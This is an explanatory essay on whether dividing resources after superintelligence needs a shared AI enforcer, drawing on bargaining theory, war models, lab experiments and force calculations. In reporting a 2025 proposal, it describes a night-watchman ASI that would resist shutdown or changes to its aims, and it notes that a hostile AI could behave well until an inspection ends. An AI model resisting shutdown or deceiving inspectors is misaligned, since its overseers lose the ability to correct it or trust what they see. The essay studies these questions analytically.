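# Why dividing resources after superintelligence still needs a shared enforcer

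## Dividing the future instead of agreeing on one goal for it

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person or institution at nearly every task. Most people who write about such systems expect that whoever controls the first ones could decide what happens to a very large part of the resources within reach, on Earth and later around other stars. The choice of a value target, meaning what an AI's builders design it to bring about or protect, is therefore a political question as well as a technical one. If several rival powers with different aims come close to building a superintelligence at the same time, one set of values may end up governing everything.

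Rivals who want to avoid this have two broad options. They can combine their values into a merged target, a single goal for the whole future that a superintelligence would pursue. Or they can agree on a partition, a division of resources in which each party rules its own share by its own values. Partition looks more modest because the parties don't have to agree on what the future is for. Several writers, the earliest in 2001, have argued that it still needs an agent with the power to enforce the division, and that this agent has to hold some values of its own.

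In a simple example that helps distinguish the options, three parties, A, B and C, hold 40, 40 and 20 percent of all reachable resources, and each has its own superintelligent AI. The figures are arbitrary, but having two equal parties and a weaker one is enough to raise most of the difficulties.

### Merging and dividing

The best-known plan for a single shared goal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew the facts. Under the plan, an AI applies this idea to all of humanity, working out what people would want if they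 knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had matured further together. It acts where those wishes agree and does not guess where they are too confused or unpredictable to read. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured another procedure, the AI would replace itself with that one.

In the example, a merged target gives A a partial say over all the resources, while a partition gives A a complete say over 40 percent and no say over the other 60. If A mostly wants to live in its own way, it loses little under a partition. If A also cares about what happens elsewhere, such as whether B creates and torments minds inside B's share, a partition leaves A with no way to intervene.

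In the same essay, Yudkowsky considered division in the form of an AI that grants every individual their own wish, and rejected it as a starting point. Somebody has to write the rules that say who counts as an individual and how the separate domains affect one another. Once the domains are running, no collective body has the authority to correct those rules, so the programmers would have to get them right on the first attempt. A collective procedure can later give power to individuals, but an individual one cannot return power to the collective, and he called it "a one-way hatch". This is an early example of the worry about lock-in, a decision about values or institutions that later generations cannot undo. Yudkowsky was writing about individual people, but the same problem applies to A, B and C, because the rules governing their partition are not part of anyone's share.

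The two options also overlap. A merged target could lead to a partition if people's combined wishes favoured one. Yudkowsky himself thought the AI should choose background rules few enough for people to learn and leave the details of individual lives alone.

### Why division appeals

Dividing the future is appealing partly because A, B and C can keep their disagreements. They need no common view on religion, the good life, or whether minds running on computers matter. They do have to negotiate boundaries and percentages, but states have long practice at that. *Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of how quickly such bargaining can go. Columbus returned from the Americas in March 1493, and within fifteen months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them, with no maps and no consensus that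 he had found a new continent. The post uses the story to warn against carving up space in similar ignorance. Other European powers, which had no part in the treaty, largely ignored the line.

Parties may also prefer a deal because they fear losing everything. Suppose that without a deal the three parties race, the winner takes all, and A, B and C have 40, 40 and 20 percent chances of winning. If the deal gives each party a share equal to its chance of winning, A expects 40 percent of the resources whether it races or signs. But A may care much more about its first few galaxies than about its last. If the value A places on resources grows with their square root, a guaranteed 40 percent is worth √0.4, or about 0.63, of what holding everything would be worth, while the race is worth only 0.4. For C, the figures are about 0.45 and 0.2. Racing may also destroy some of the resources. If it destroys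 a tenth, A expects only 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percent, from the race, so it does better with the deal even if it values every galaxy equally.

A party that wants all or nothing gains nothing from a share and would rather gamble on getting everything. The case for dividing therefore assumes rivals who are at least roughly content with a share.

This fear can do harm before anyone wins. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an alignment researcher's 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), warns that if one or a few actors control the most powerful AIs, those who have fallen behind might take drastic measures, even start a nuclear war, because they see an enemy's decisive advantage as the alternative. C is in that position in the example, and an assured 20 percent would give C much less reason to strike first. Merging is also meant to reduce this fear. Yudkowsky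 wanted a target that left people no motive to fight over how the AI starts out.

### The argument in steps

The appeal rests on the word "assured", and the argument for an enforcer begins there.

1. Rivals will give up the race only for shares that they can count on. If C expects A and B to take its 20 percent later, the offer of 20 percent is worth little to C now.
2. A share that a party can count on needs power behind it, enough to stop the strongest party, or an alliance, from taking more. Promises alone fall to the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason and power to break it.
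3. Power on this scale needs direction. Whoever or whatever wields it must tell an invasion from a trade mission and an arms plant from a factory, and must have grounds for acting against one and leaving the other alone.
4. The direction amounts to a value target. It cannot be A's own target, because B and C would then hold their shares at A's pleasure, and the same goes for B's and C's. All three have to accept it.
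5. This common target can be small. It has to cover the terms on which the parties live side by side, and it can leave out most of what each does at home.

The enforcer is the agent or system that fills this role, and the small set of values or rules it holds is a thin target. If all five steps hold, partition reduces what rivals must agree on, but they still have to agree on something.

Step 1 is hard to deny, since it only spells out what a cautious party wants from a deal. Step 2 is disputed, because holding territory may take far fewer resources than seizing it, a condition called defence dominance. C could then perhaps guard its own 20 percent without outside help. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that favours an enforcer, accepts that if space is defence dominant, each star or galaxy could govern itself without much fear of conquest.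 Forethought's case for an enforcer then rests on other harms, such as a settlement that destroys far more than itself. Deterrence might also substitute for an enforcer. A commenter under the 2025 post asked why states need a superintelligence to make commitments binding, when they could already agree that anyone who breaks a rule faces nuclear attack from the others.

Even an enforcer that only applies a written treaty needs some values, because treaties have gaps and a superintelligence that fills one has to choose how. The 2025 post suggests having a body of people or AIs settle ambiguities, or instructing the AI to work out what a fair bargain between the powers would be. But "fair" is a value, and A, B and C may not mean the same thing by it. One could object that "values" is too grand a word in steps 3 and 4, but I think this objection is about how much the enforcer must value, and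 the enforcer would still need some target.

Step 5 draws objections from two sides. Some people will want the enforcer to do more than keep the peace. *Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies* lists futures that nearly everyone should be willing to rule out now, including immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering, with the caveat that some of the list may be less universal than it looks. Others doubt that a small target is much easier to agree on than a large one. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay gives some support to the view that it is easier, with a rule that preventing a narrow range of outcomes should take less consensus than steering towards one. But he had second thoughts before he finished the essay, and moved the rule from the core of his design to the optional extras.

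### Where the idea comes from

A thin enforcer would resemble the minimal state that Nozick (1974) defended in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. Nozick attributed its other name, the night-watchman state, to "classical liberal theory" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2023). He also took seriously the anarchist objection that any state violates rights when it claims a monopoly of force. He answered that a state could grow out of anarchy without anyone intending it and without violating anyone's rights. A jointly built enforcer could not be defended as unplanned, because A, B and C would have to design it and consent to the design.

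The last part of the book comes closest to partition. Nozick argued there that the structure of the minimal state is what can be rescued from the utopian tradition, because it is a framework within which different communities can each pursue their own idea of a good life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, this framework presupposes rights that people have before any government or contract, and that forbid certain acts even when those acts would serve the greater social good. Nozick admitted that he had no precise theory of what those rights rest on. So even a minimal state depends on a moral position that many philosophers reject, which is some evidence for step 4.

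Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, considered a similar structure for superintelligences three years before he proposed his merged target. He was responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in peaceful, self-governing communities called polises. Yudkowsky doubted that the peace would last. He argued that if each new superintelligence founds its own polis, one will eventually be an aggressor and swallow everyone who is not already behind impregnable defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Perfect defences would instead allow a "hell polis", whose rulers torture vast numbers of minds while nobody outside can break in.

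Yudkowsky's remedy was the "Sysop", one underlying operating system for the solar system and later for all human space. People living then could stay on Earth or move into software with a six-billionth share of the solar system. The Sysop could be nearly invisible to them. An owner could do anything with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, he would get an error message. Yudkowsky did not treat the Sysop as good in itself. He would lose his reason for expecting one if someone showed that neither the aggressor nor the hell polis was a real problem, or that a Sysop would not help.

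*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including how territory is allocated. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligence that acts only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" while people inside it pursue their own goals. By this definition, an enforcer strong enough to hold A, B and C to their shares is a singleton, even if enforcing those shares is its only goal. This may be unwelcome to people drawn to partition because it has no single ruler. Bostrom also names the main danger, which is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

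Bostrom also described a version with no separate ruler, in which a moral code could tell its followers to favour others who follow it. With enough followers and workable monitoring, holdouts would find it in their interest to join. Such a code might keep A, B and C to their shares without a machine to enforce them, but all three would have to adopt the same code. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he returned to the idea of an enforcer, this time as a machine that the parties to a treaty build together.

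The 2025 post applied the idea to today's great powers. Its author suggests that a leading actor or coalition build a superintelligence tasked with maintaining world peace, possibly as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China that averts an all-out race. It would protect states from one another, as Nozick's night watchman protects citizens. It would also block early claims to space, leaving the division of the universe until people are wiser and safer. The author later learned that Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, and the AI researcher David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, under almost the same name.

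In August 2026, Forethought proposed extending the watchman to space, building on a passing suggestion in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a copy, so that each new settlement had its own enforcer. All the copies would enforce one short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. This proposal is the closest to the five steps, and its last rule would limit what owners can do within their own shares. Forethought would probably oppose the whole plan without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only this narrow code, a condition it calls a crux.

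## Why a promised share does not hold by itself

Suppose that A, B and C sign their treaty and take 40, 40 and 20 percent. Each knows what the others want, and each would rather live under the treaty than fight. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that such an agreement is worth little unless a common power makes the parties afraid to break it. The modern version of the argument doesn't depend on the low opinion of human nature that people often read into Hobbes. It applies to parties who are calm, well informed and no greedier than most, and it gives an exact condition under which the treaty fails.

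### A deal that both sides want

The modern version dates from 1995, when the political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided. One reason is that each side gains by seeming stronger or more determined than it is, so neither believes the other's claims. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning changed little in Berlin, where officials expected some bluster.

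The commitment problem remains even when neither side hides anything from the other. Superintelligent negotiators might detect every bluff and still find that the other side will have good reason to break its promise.

Fearon's simplest example has two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. In many other games, people who expect to meet again keep their promises because cheats are likely to be punished next time, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't retaliate.

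A larger conflict works the same way if striking first brings a big enough advantage. Suppose a war between two evenly matched parties would destroy a fifth of everything. If whoever attacks first wins more than 62.5 percent of the time, attacking is worth more than 0.625 × 0.8, or half of the original total. Each side then needs more than half to stay peaceful, which no division can give them both. Fearon doubted that any real war had started for this reason alone. Even in 1914, leaders who believed strongly in attacking first did not reason like the gunslingers, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought a first-strike advantage contributes to war by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, so that other disputes become harder to settle.

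### Why the side in decline attacks

The more common danger, in Fearon's view, comes from a change in strength over time. Leave C aside, and suppose that A is getting stronger relative to B. The resources they dispute produce a value of 1 in every period, which might be a year. The model needs four quantities:

- p is A's chance of winning a war now.
- p' is A's chance of winning from the next period on.
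- c is the part of each period's value that a war would cost B.
- d is the weight B puts on the next period compared with this one. A steady income of 1 is then worth 1/(1 − d) in total.

The winner of a war takes everything permanently. If B attacks now, it expects 1 − p − c in every period, which adds up to (1 − p − c)/(1 − d).

If B waits, the most that A can offer today is everything, worth 1. From the next period on, A is stronger and need give B only what B could win by fighting then, which is 1 − p' − c per period. A can promise more, but it will have no reason to pay once it is stronger, and B knows this. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(1 − p' − c)/(1 − d). Comparing the two and cancelling terms, B does better to attack at once when

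d·p' − p > c(1 − d).

The formula holds while p' + c is at most 1. Beyond that point a later war would be worth less than nothing to B, so A could leave it with nothing at all. (Fearon counts the cost of war as a single sum. Spreading that sum over all periods gives the version used here.)

With d = 0.95, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the two sides are evenly matched today, and B would permanently lose a fifth of everything by going to war. Peace survives only if p' stays below about 0.54. If A's chance of winning is going to rise to 0.75, B attacks now, because attacking is worth 6 to it and waiting is worth at most 1.95. Both sides know that a permanent equal split would be worth 10 to each of them, but B still attacks because A cannot make its future self honour the split.

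The small shift outweighs the large losses from war because, in this model, A makes the demands and keeps everything that peace saves. From the second period on, A pushes B down to what B could get by fighting, so B loses as much as it would in a war, whether or not one happens. Waiting gives B 1 instead of 0.3 in the first period, but it weakens B's position in every later period. At d = 0.95, those later periods together weigh 19 times as much as the first.

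For the same reason, patience makes things worse. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the highest p' that still keeps the peace falls as B cares more about the future:

| Weight on the next period (d) | Highest p' that keeps the peace |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 |

Parties who are dividing galaxies presumably care about the very long run, which puts them near the bottom of this table.

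The thresholds depend on who makes the offers. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) assumes that the declining side makes them and so keeps what peace saves. If war destroys a fifth of the total value, the breaking point under his inequality is a p' of about 0.79 instead of 0.54, and the case with p' = 0.75 stays peaceful. Real bargaining probably falls between the two assumptions, so 0.54 is close to a worst case. Even under Powell's assumption, peace fails once the shift is big enough.

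Powell also showed that the problem is general. Suppose two sides are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Each can lock in part of the stream by force, but force wastes some of it, and the amount each can lock in changes over time. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by force. Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, and in the first-strike problem, where a side that chooses to talk gives the other a chance to attack first.

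A related problem arises when the thing under negotiation is a source of power. Powell's example is the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up high ground is weaker in later talks and so faces further demands. In his model, small concessions that shift power smoothly do not lead to war, but a concession that shifts it sharply can. In a division of space, giving up a star system from which the new owner could attack all its neighbours might be such a concession, although nobody knows whether geography will matter that much between stars.

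Fearon's historical example was the First World War. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. They had reason to worry even if Russia never attacked, because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and Austria would have to accept it. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thought such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. C, with its 20 percent, could reason the same way about A and B without believing that either wants to conquer it.

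*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points to a large gap in Fearon's and Powell's models, which predict that a rising state will avoid war because its position improves with time. Yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War, and they went to war. The theory of preventive attack therefore explains only some wars, and the parties to a treaty would have to worry about their rising neighbours as well as their declining ones.

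Fearon described ways to solve this problem. A, the rising side, can give up some of its new strength. When one European power gained territory, for example, it sometimes allowed the others compensating gains. Arms limits rest on the same principle. B could also avoid the problem if it could bind itself to fight in the next period rather than accept worse terms, because A would then gain nothing by raising its demands. But both solutions require a party to commit itself, which the parties could not do in the first place.

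### Equal shares drift apart

Even if a treaty gives A and B equal shares, one can still outgrow the other, because the treaty divides resources on the day of signing and the owners then put them to use. Suppose both reinvest, and A's holdings grow by 20 percent a period while B's grow by 10 percent. After 50 periods A has about 9,100 times what it started with and B has about 117 times, so A is more than 77 times as large. This can happen without either side breaking a promise. A may have saved more, designed better machines or received stars with more resources, while B preferred to spend more of its income on living well.

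Suppose, as a rough rule, that a party's chance of winning a war equals its share of the pair's combined resources. After one period, A's chance has risen from 0.50 to 0.52, which is too small a step to provoke an attack, even in the harsher model with d = 0.95 and c = 0.2. After 16 periods it has passed 0.80. A war would then gain B nothing, so A can leave it nothing. In the model, A avoids war by giving B a generous share in the early periods, including about 71 percent of everything in the first, and later stops giving it anything. B loses the share that the treaty promised it permanently, even though no war takes place.

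Whether B gives in slowly or attacks depends on how fast the two sides grow. If the same two growth rates apply to each month instead of each year, and B still values next year at 0.95 of this one, then after a year A is nearly three times as large as B. Its chance of winning is about 0.74, far above the 0.54 that would keep the peace, so B attacks at the start. Renegotiating every month does not help, because the most A can then offer is one month of everything, which is small compared with what B loses over the following years.

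Superintelligence could speed things up in this way. Human economies grow slowly partly because people take decades to raise and train. Two equal economies growing at 4 and 2 percent a year would take about 224 years to differ in size by a factor of 77. An economy run by AI could copy its workers as soon as it had the chips to run them, and its factories could build more factories. It could also use its best AI to design a better one, so a small lead might widen by itself. If a rival makes such an advance in software, satellite images may not show it, and B may learn of the shift only after it has happened. Nobody knows how large these effects would be, and they might partly cancel out if designs leak or if every party's AI improves at a similar pace.

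*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds a superintelligence. It claims that hidden information and especially the commitment problem create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. In the model, a state about to gain a decisive lead has a p' close to 1, so its rivals have little reason to believe any offer it makes.

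### Suing for a share, or guarding it

A contract between companies normally holds because the party that breaks it can expect to lose in court. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model a contest between humans and AIs with conflicting goals. They find that by default each side's best strategy is to disempower or destroy the other, although both would do better at peace. They think that giving AIs the right to make contracts would not let the two sides simply agree to spare each other. If one side broke that agreement, nobody would be left to take it to court.

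One proposal for preventing attacks is to rely on ordinary trade. Each small exchange leaves both sides a little better off, and over many years the gains could grow so large that an attacker would lose far more than it gained. This argument is strong where the parties need one another, but weaker when each share can supply its owner with nearly everything, which is one of the attractions of a partition. The small contracts also need courts that both sides obey, so even trade relies on a modest common enforcer.

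Each party could instead guard its own share. Powell describes a problem with this that does not depend on shifting power. If arms are expensive, a party must keep paying for them as long as the threat lasts, while a successful war would end both the threat and the expense. Suppose that A and B each spend 12 percent of the total on forces that successfully deter the other. Together they give up 24 percent forever, while a war would destroy 20 percent. If both are very patient, at least one of them does better by attacking. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that he worried about a similar problem. If the United States had to maintain an overwhelming deterrent indefinitely, he feared, the cost would drive it to either war or some form of dictatorship. The United States then paid for deterrence for decades without either result, so the incentive to attack can exist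 without leading to war.

### Anarchy in the laboratory

This theory assumes rational parties, and people don't always behave as it predicts. Little historical evidence exists on how people behaved without any government, as *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles* points out, so economists have set up small anarchies in the laboratory.

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested Fearon's model of changing power directly in an experiment. Pairs of people divided a resource over repeated rounds, for real money. One proposed a split, and the other could accept or reject it. A rejection set off a costly lottery, and its winner took the whole resource. The players knew that their odds in the lottery would change, and Tingley varied the probability that the game would continue. Bargaining broke down more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially once players had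 experience. Researchers usually expect the reverse from repeated games, but the result matches the table above. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017), which measured players' emotional arousal through their skin, also found that people reject offers when they expect the other side's power to grow.

*Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) is the closest test of an enforcer. In each of 30 rounds, ten students chose to be producers or predators. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, and predators lived off what they could take. With the payoffs Duffy and Kim chose, theory predicts that without an enforcer seven of the ten will be predators, earning 60 cents a round, while the other three will be producers who spend 70 percent of their time on defence and earn 41 cents.

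In half of the sessions, a randomly chosen eleventh player acted as a government and announced each round how much time every producer had to spend on defence. Theory then predicts that the government will demand 80 percent, that nobody will find predation worthwhile, and that everyone will earn $1.20.

The results came close to both predictions. Over the last ten rounds, slightly more than seven of the ten players were predators in the sessions without a government, compared with an average of 0.57 in the sessions with one. In one session without a government, producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defence in those rounds. Twice during that session, all ten players became predators and nobody made anything.

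Safety reduced earnings, however. If everyone had trusted everyone else and produced full time, each would have earned six dollars a round by the same payoff rule. All three players who acted as government seem to have noticed this. After finding that 80 percent worked, each later tried 70 percent to see whether the others would still behave, with little success.

The experiment supports the claim that a central power can stop predation that separate defenders fail to stop, but it is limited evidence about A, B and C because Duffy and Kim left out the hardest parts of the problem. Their government earned exactly what a producer earned, so it had no reason to abuse its position, and it could not go back on an announcement. It made people defend themselves and never had to fight anyone, whereas an enforcer of shares would have to overpower a strong and unwilling party. Nobody could save goods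 from one round to the next, so no player ever outgrew the others.

The strength of attack relative to defence also matters in such games. Anderton's *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (1997) tested a prediction that the amount of theft depends on this balance, and found that players settled close to the predicted level within a few rounds. So an enforcer may have much less to do where territory is easy to defend. Nozick's hope that a state could grow by itself out of private protective groups found less support. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), players could produce, plunder or protect, and some could also form groups and pool their resources. Forming groups did not increase cooperation and may have made the conflict worse.

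The best evidence against the commitment problem comes from *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), in which 198 people played in fixed pairs for a prize of 100 tokens in each of 30 rounds. A coin toss could award the prize to one player, but either could ignore the result and start a contest, in which each spent tokens to improve their odds of winning. A player who chose well could expect to gain 25 tokens from a contest and nothing from accepting a lost toss, so in theory the loser never accepts. The pairs avoided conflict 54 percent of the time when the toss was automatic and free, 41 percent when they could choose whether to toss, and 20 percent when tossing cost each of them 5 tokens. Among the pairs who paid, both players accepted the result 76 percent of the time. The people who paid for the toss seem to have been those who meant to honour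 it.

Talking helped in a different game, described in *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016). Players in five countries, in groups of five, each had ten tokens a round to spend on production, theft or protection. In theory, selfish players would each put seven tokens into theft and earn 39 units, though each could earn 70 if all five only produced. When the groups could chat online before and between blocks of rounds, theft fell by more than half. They did better than groups in a sister study who had the option of a compulsory protection scheme. Threats do not seem to explain the improvement, because groups that talked more about punishing thieves had no better results.

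These findings count against any claim that promises are worthless without an enforcer, but they come from settings where promises are easier to keep. The players met the same partners repeatedly, and the loser of one coin toss could expect to win another. Nobody could eliminate a partner, and nobody's power grew from round to round. Tingley's players, whose odds did change and who could lose everything in one lottery, broke off bargaining more often as the future became more important to them. A, B and C would be in a position more like theirs, with far more at stake than a few dollars, and with AIs that may or may not share the students' reluctance to break their word.

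## Policing borders and preventing an arms buildup

If A, B and C can't rely on one another's promises, an enforcer has to find out what each of them is doing, judge whether it breaks the treaty, and stop it if it does. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes such a system for Earth, which would stop invasions and large biological attacks, prevent or audit rival superintelligences, and resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims. National governments would still handle smaller crimes, including individual murders.

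### Stopping an invasion

An invasion is the easiest breach to see coming, because armies need fuel, vehicles and roads. The US State Department's *Freedom From War* (1961), a disarmament programme that the United States put before the United Nations, proposed posting observers at ports, railway centres, motorways and air bases to report any massing of troops. It also proposed that states announce large manoeuvres in advance, giving the place, scale and duration. Such notices let observers tell a planned exercise from an unannounced column of tanks.

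The 2025 post describes a scenario in which Russia prepares to invade Poland. The enforcer tells Russia that it has noticed, and that the attack will fail because the enforcer is far stronger. The author thinks it would then be rational for Russia to back down. If Russia went ahead anyway, the enforcer would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone, though the author doesn't explain how. Tanks and ships have crews, so avoiding injuries probably depends on warning them in time to leave.

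Deciding what counts as an invasion is harder than detecting one. A commenter under the post pointed out that ideas like "initiating violence" are hard to define. A might send police officers into C's territory to arrest a fugitive, move thousands of unarmed settlers across the border, or blockade C's ports without entering its territory. A rule that mentions only soldiers would miss all of these cases, but a rule against any harmful pressure would forbid much of ordinary diplomacy. Disputes over who owns a territory, such as Taiwan, make the problem harder because the two sides disagree about where the border is.

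The author would also have the enforcer stop extortion in negotiations. Another commenter objected that most bargaining uses leverage, and that major powers would not want to give it up. A third pointed out that banning war changes every negotiation. States now bargain knowing that someone may fight if the talks fail. If nobody can fight, failed talks leave things as they are, which favours whoever is happy with that. An enforcer that only keeps the peace would therefore still influence who gets what.

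### How strong it has to be

The warning to Russia works only if it is true. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a simple model of combat that gives a rough idea of the force required. Suppose the enforcer has N units of force, its opponents have M, and every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Let q be the relative quality of the enforcer's units, which is the rate at which one of them destroys opposing units divided by the rate at which one opposing unit destroys the enforcer's. If one opposing unit destroys one of the enforcer's units per period, the enforcer loses units at the rate M and its opponents lose them at the rate q·N.

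With these rates, q·N² − M² stays constant throughout the fight. The enforcer wins if this quantity is positive, so it needs

N > M/√q.

Under Lanchester's square law, numbers matter more than quality because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose the treaty lets A, B and C hold one unit of force each. An enforcer with equally good units needs more than three to beat them together, which is over half of all arms. If its units are nine times as good, it needs just over one, or about a quarter of all arms. "Nine times as good" could mean that its weapons hit three times as often and survive three times as many hits. The table shows the force the enforcer must exceed in several cases, with the corresponding share of all arms in brackets.

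| What the enforcer must be able to do | Units at equal quality | Units at nine times the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Beat any one party | 1 (25%) | 0.33 (10%) |
| Beat all three, one after another | 1.73 (37%) | 0.58 (16%) |
| Beat all three together | 3 (50%) | 1 (25%) |
| Beat all three together and lose under a tenth of its force | 6.9 (70%) | 2.3 (43%) |

Cold War planners mostly aimed for the top row, a force stronger than any single state. Musto (2020), in *Atoms for Police*, a history of American ideas about a nuclear-armed United Nations, describes a secret British plan from 1958 in which Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, called for a world police force with "unquestioned military superiority over any of the disarmed nations". President Kennedy told the General Assembly in 1961 that a UN force should grow until no state could challenge it. But a force that can beat any single state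 may still lose to an alliance, and the danger for C is an alliance of A and B. To beat those two, an enforcer of equal quality needs more than two units if it fights alone, or just over one if C fights alongside it. The requirement of three covers the worst case, in which A, B and C all turn on the enforcer, each hoping to end up dominant.

The model leaves out terrain, surprise and distance. It also predicts who wins without counting what the loser destroys first, which is a serious gap when the loser has nuclear weapons. Sandys wanted his force to carry small nuclear weapons in case a state broke the rules. In 1962, according to Musto, the American negotiator Arthur Dean refused to rule out nuclear arms for a UN force. He asked what would happen if everyone else disarmed but some irresponsible group had kept or secretly built a bomb. An enforcer with nuclear weapons could threaten to retaliate,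 but it could not undo the first attack. To protect cities, it would have to find the attacker's weapons before they were used or intercept them.

The figures also depend on a cap on the parties' forces. Suppose each party's forces grow by 10 percent a period, like the slower economy in the earlier example. After 50 periods, A, B and C have about 352 units between them, so the enforcer needs more than 352 units of equal quality, or more than 117 that are nine times as good. If it still had only one unit, that unit would have to be about 124,000 times as good as theirs. Without a limit on what the parties may build, there is no limit on how strong the enforcer may need to be. The enforcer therefore has to stop a buildup even if nobody has crossed a border.

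### Factories, chips and laboratories

Counting finished weapons isn't enough, because a party can build more. Suppose the enforcer has 1.5 units at nine times the quality of the parties' units. It can beat any force smaller than 4.5 units, which is 1.5 more than the three parties may hold together. If each party could convert its car plants to make half a unit a month, the enforcer would have three months to stop one cheat, or one month if all three cheated. If automated factories could make half a unit a day, it would have one to three days. The faster civilian industry can switch to weapons, the more closely the enforcer has to watch it.

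This suggests defining a party as in breach, whatever its intentions, if it could build enough force to overcome the enforcer's margin before the enforcer could stop it. But if C becomes very good at making cars, its factories may put it in breach even though nobody in C wants a war. The enforcer then has to restrict C's growth, station inspectors in its plants or acquire more force itself. Each option burdens C or the other parties, and inspectors would see much of what C's companies want to keep secret.

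Computing power is harder to police because its owner can change its use without rebuilding anything. Chips that run a country's hospital records during the day could run a weapons-design system at night. An inspector could count the chips and measure the electricity they use, but would also have to know what they are computing. A limit on the total number of chips would be easier to check, but it would also prevent the useful work that additional chips could have done.

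Research is even harder to police, because nobody can be sure in advance which discoveries will have military uses. In 1962 the United States proposed that states in a disarmed world should report every basic discovery with military potential, so that experts could study it. But even experts can be badly wrong about work in their own field. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that the designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. An inspector who read their plans would probably have made the same mistake.

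Superintelligence would make this enforcement more urgent. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is that superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not any AI escapes control. If he is right, the enforcer would need to monitor even laboratories whose AI obeys every instruction. It would have to track their research, because waiting for a weapon to appear could leave it no time to respond.

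### Auditing rival superintelligences

The 2025 post treats other superintelligences as the biggest threat to the enforcer. The enforcer could forbid the training runs that might produce them, or it could let its rivals build them and check that they would never do what the enforcer exists to prevent. The author expects that such a check might require extensive oversight of training. An inspector who sees only the finished system has to judge it by its behaviour, and a capable system with hostile aims could behave well until the inspection ended. An inspector who oversees training can also examine the data, the instructions and the methods.

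In principle, any system that could help its owner defeat or evade the enforcer would be a breach. No one can test for that directly without letting the system try. The enforcer would therefore probably have to set a capability threshold above which it examines every system before permitting it, and perhaps a higher threshold above which it permits none.

That ceiling depends on how capable the enforcer is. In Lanchester's terms, suppose it has 1.2 units at nine times the parties' quality, which is enough to beat all three together. If the parties' AIs then design better weapons that make their forces four times as good, the enforcer's advantage in quality falls from 9 to 2.25, and it can beat only 1.8 units. It could still defeat A or B alone but would lose to the two of them together. An enforcer that only counted weapons would miss this change, because no party has added any.

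For this reason the author gives the enforcer a duty to improve itself or to build more powerful successors that share its aims. As it improves, it can safely permit more powerful AIs elsewhere. A fixed enforcer could keep control only by freezing everyone else's AI at the level it can handle, and countries that want better medicine or faster growth would have a strong reason to get rid of it. The parties could instead agree to freeze all AI, including the enforcer's, but they would give up those benefits for good.

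The enforcer would need chips, energy and money to improve itself. The author is undecided about where these would come from but suggests letting the enforcer earn them by taking part ethically in the world economy. It would then not have to ask A, B and C for funds every year. However, it would also compete with the firms it inspects, and they might reasonably suspect it of refusing permits for business reasons. A fixed tax on all three parties would avoid this conflict of interest, but a party could then weaken the enforcer by not paying.

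The post also considers having the United States and China each build a watchman, with the two overseeing each other, so that neither country would have to trust a single machine. But if the American system tried to stop an invasion and the Chinese system tried to stop the American one, something would have to settle the dispute, and the post leaves open what that would be.

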